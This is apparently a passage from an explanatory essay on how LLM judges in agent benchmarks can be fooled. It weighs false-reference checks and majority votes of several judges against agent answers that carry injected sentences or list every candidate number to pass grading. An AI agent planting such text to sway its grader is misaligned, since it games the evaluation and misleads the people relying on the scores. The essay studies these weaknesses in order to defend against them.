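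However, the attack in these experiments was only a reworded copy of the question, with no instruction to the judge. Liu, Kondo and colleagues chose it because modern models had seemed fairly resistant to direct injection in their early experiments, for which they give no figures. The standard judge prompt included a rule to pass any input that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question arguably does. The prompt for the false reference repeated that rule and added that rephrased questions count, so it instructed the judge to accept the kind of text that the test was meant to expose. The results show that the procedure can work, but they don't measure how well it detects injected commands.

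A false reference of the same type as the true answer, such as "7" for a number of orders, is a fairer test than "Penguin". "Penguin" is so unlike a number of orders that a judge might reject the agent's response even when an injected sentence would have worked with a plausible reference. Using "7" would also expose an agent that answers with every number from 1 to 20, because that list contains both 3 and 7.

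Unreliable injections are harder to catch. If an injected sentence has an independent 30% chance of working in each call, it will succeed with the true reference and fail with the false one 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time, and the code would accept those answers. With five false references and a rule that any pass counts as an attack, the figure falls to 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or about 5%.

The extra calls would also cause more false alarms on honest answers. GPT-4o flagged 19 of the 587 correct answers that it had passed with the true reference, or about 3%. If false alarms were independent across references, checking against five false references would flag about 15%. Liu, Kondo and colleagues suggest combining the verdicts from several false references into a consensus, which would reduce false alarms but let more of the unreliable injections through.

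### Majority votes

A benchmark can also use several judges and take the majority verdict. *Surfer 2* describes a vote of five "independent" GPT-4.1 judges for WebArena. For WebVoyager, the team used three GPT-4o calls, each with the last five screenshots. The voting was meant to reduce random variation and the effect of one judge's mistakes, not to stop injection.

If each of five judges has an independent chance *f* of obeying an injected sentence, the chance that at least three obey is

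10*f*³(1 − *f*)² + 5*f*⁴(1 − *f*) + *f*⁵

With *f* = 0.3, the three terms are about 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which add up to about 16%, so the vote would roughly halve the flip rate.

Five calls to the same model with the same prompt probably aren't independent. A flip rate of 30% could mean that the injected sentence works on any wrong answer 30% of the time. It could also mean that the sentence always works on 30% of wrong answers and never on the rest. In the second case, all five calls would fail on the same answers, and the flip rate would stay at 30%.

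| Flip rate of each judge | Majority of five, independent | Majority of five, identical |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 30% | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% |

Real judges will usually fall somewhere in between. A vote among copies of the judge in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* would gain almost nothing, because that judge gave the same verdict on 99.1% of repeated items. A vote might help more in *Surfer 2*, which reports that a judge's verdicts varied substantially even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. However, the paper doesn't report how often its five judges made the same mistake.

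The agent in *Surfer 2* also has its own judge, which reviews each proposed answer and tells the agent to keep working if it finds a problem. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it means that one language model has already accepted any wrong answer the agent submits after the review. The benchmark's judges may therefore be more likely to accept that answer too than they would an average wrong answer.

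Using different models should make the judges' failures less alike, but a majority vote can still be easier to manipulate than the most resistant judge. Suppose three judges follow an injected sentence 90%, 30% and 5% of the time. These rates are invented, but the graders in the June 2026 study of student answers differed about as much. If the judges fail independently, a majority will follow it about 30% of the time, so the developer would do much better to use the most resistant judge alone.

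Requiring all three judges to approve would cut the flip rate to about 1.4%. But if each judge accepts 95% of correct answers and their mistakes are independent, the panel would reject about 14% of correct answers.
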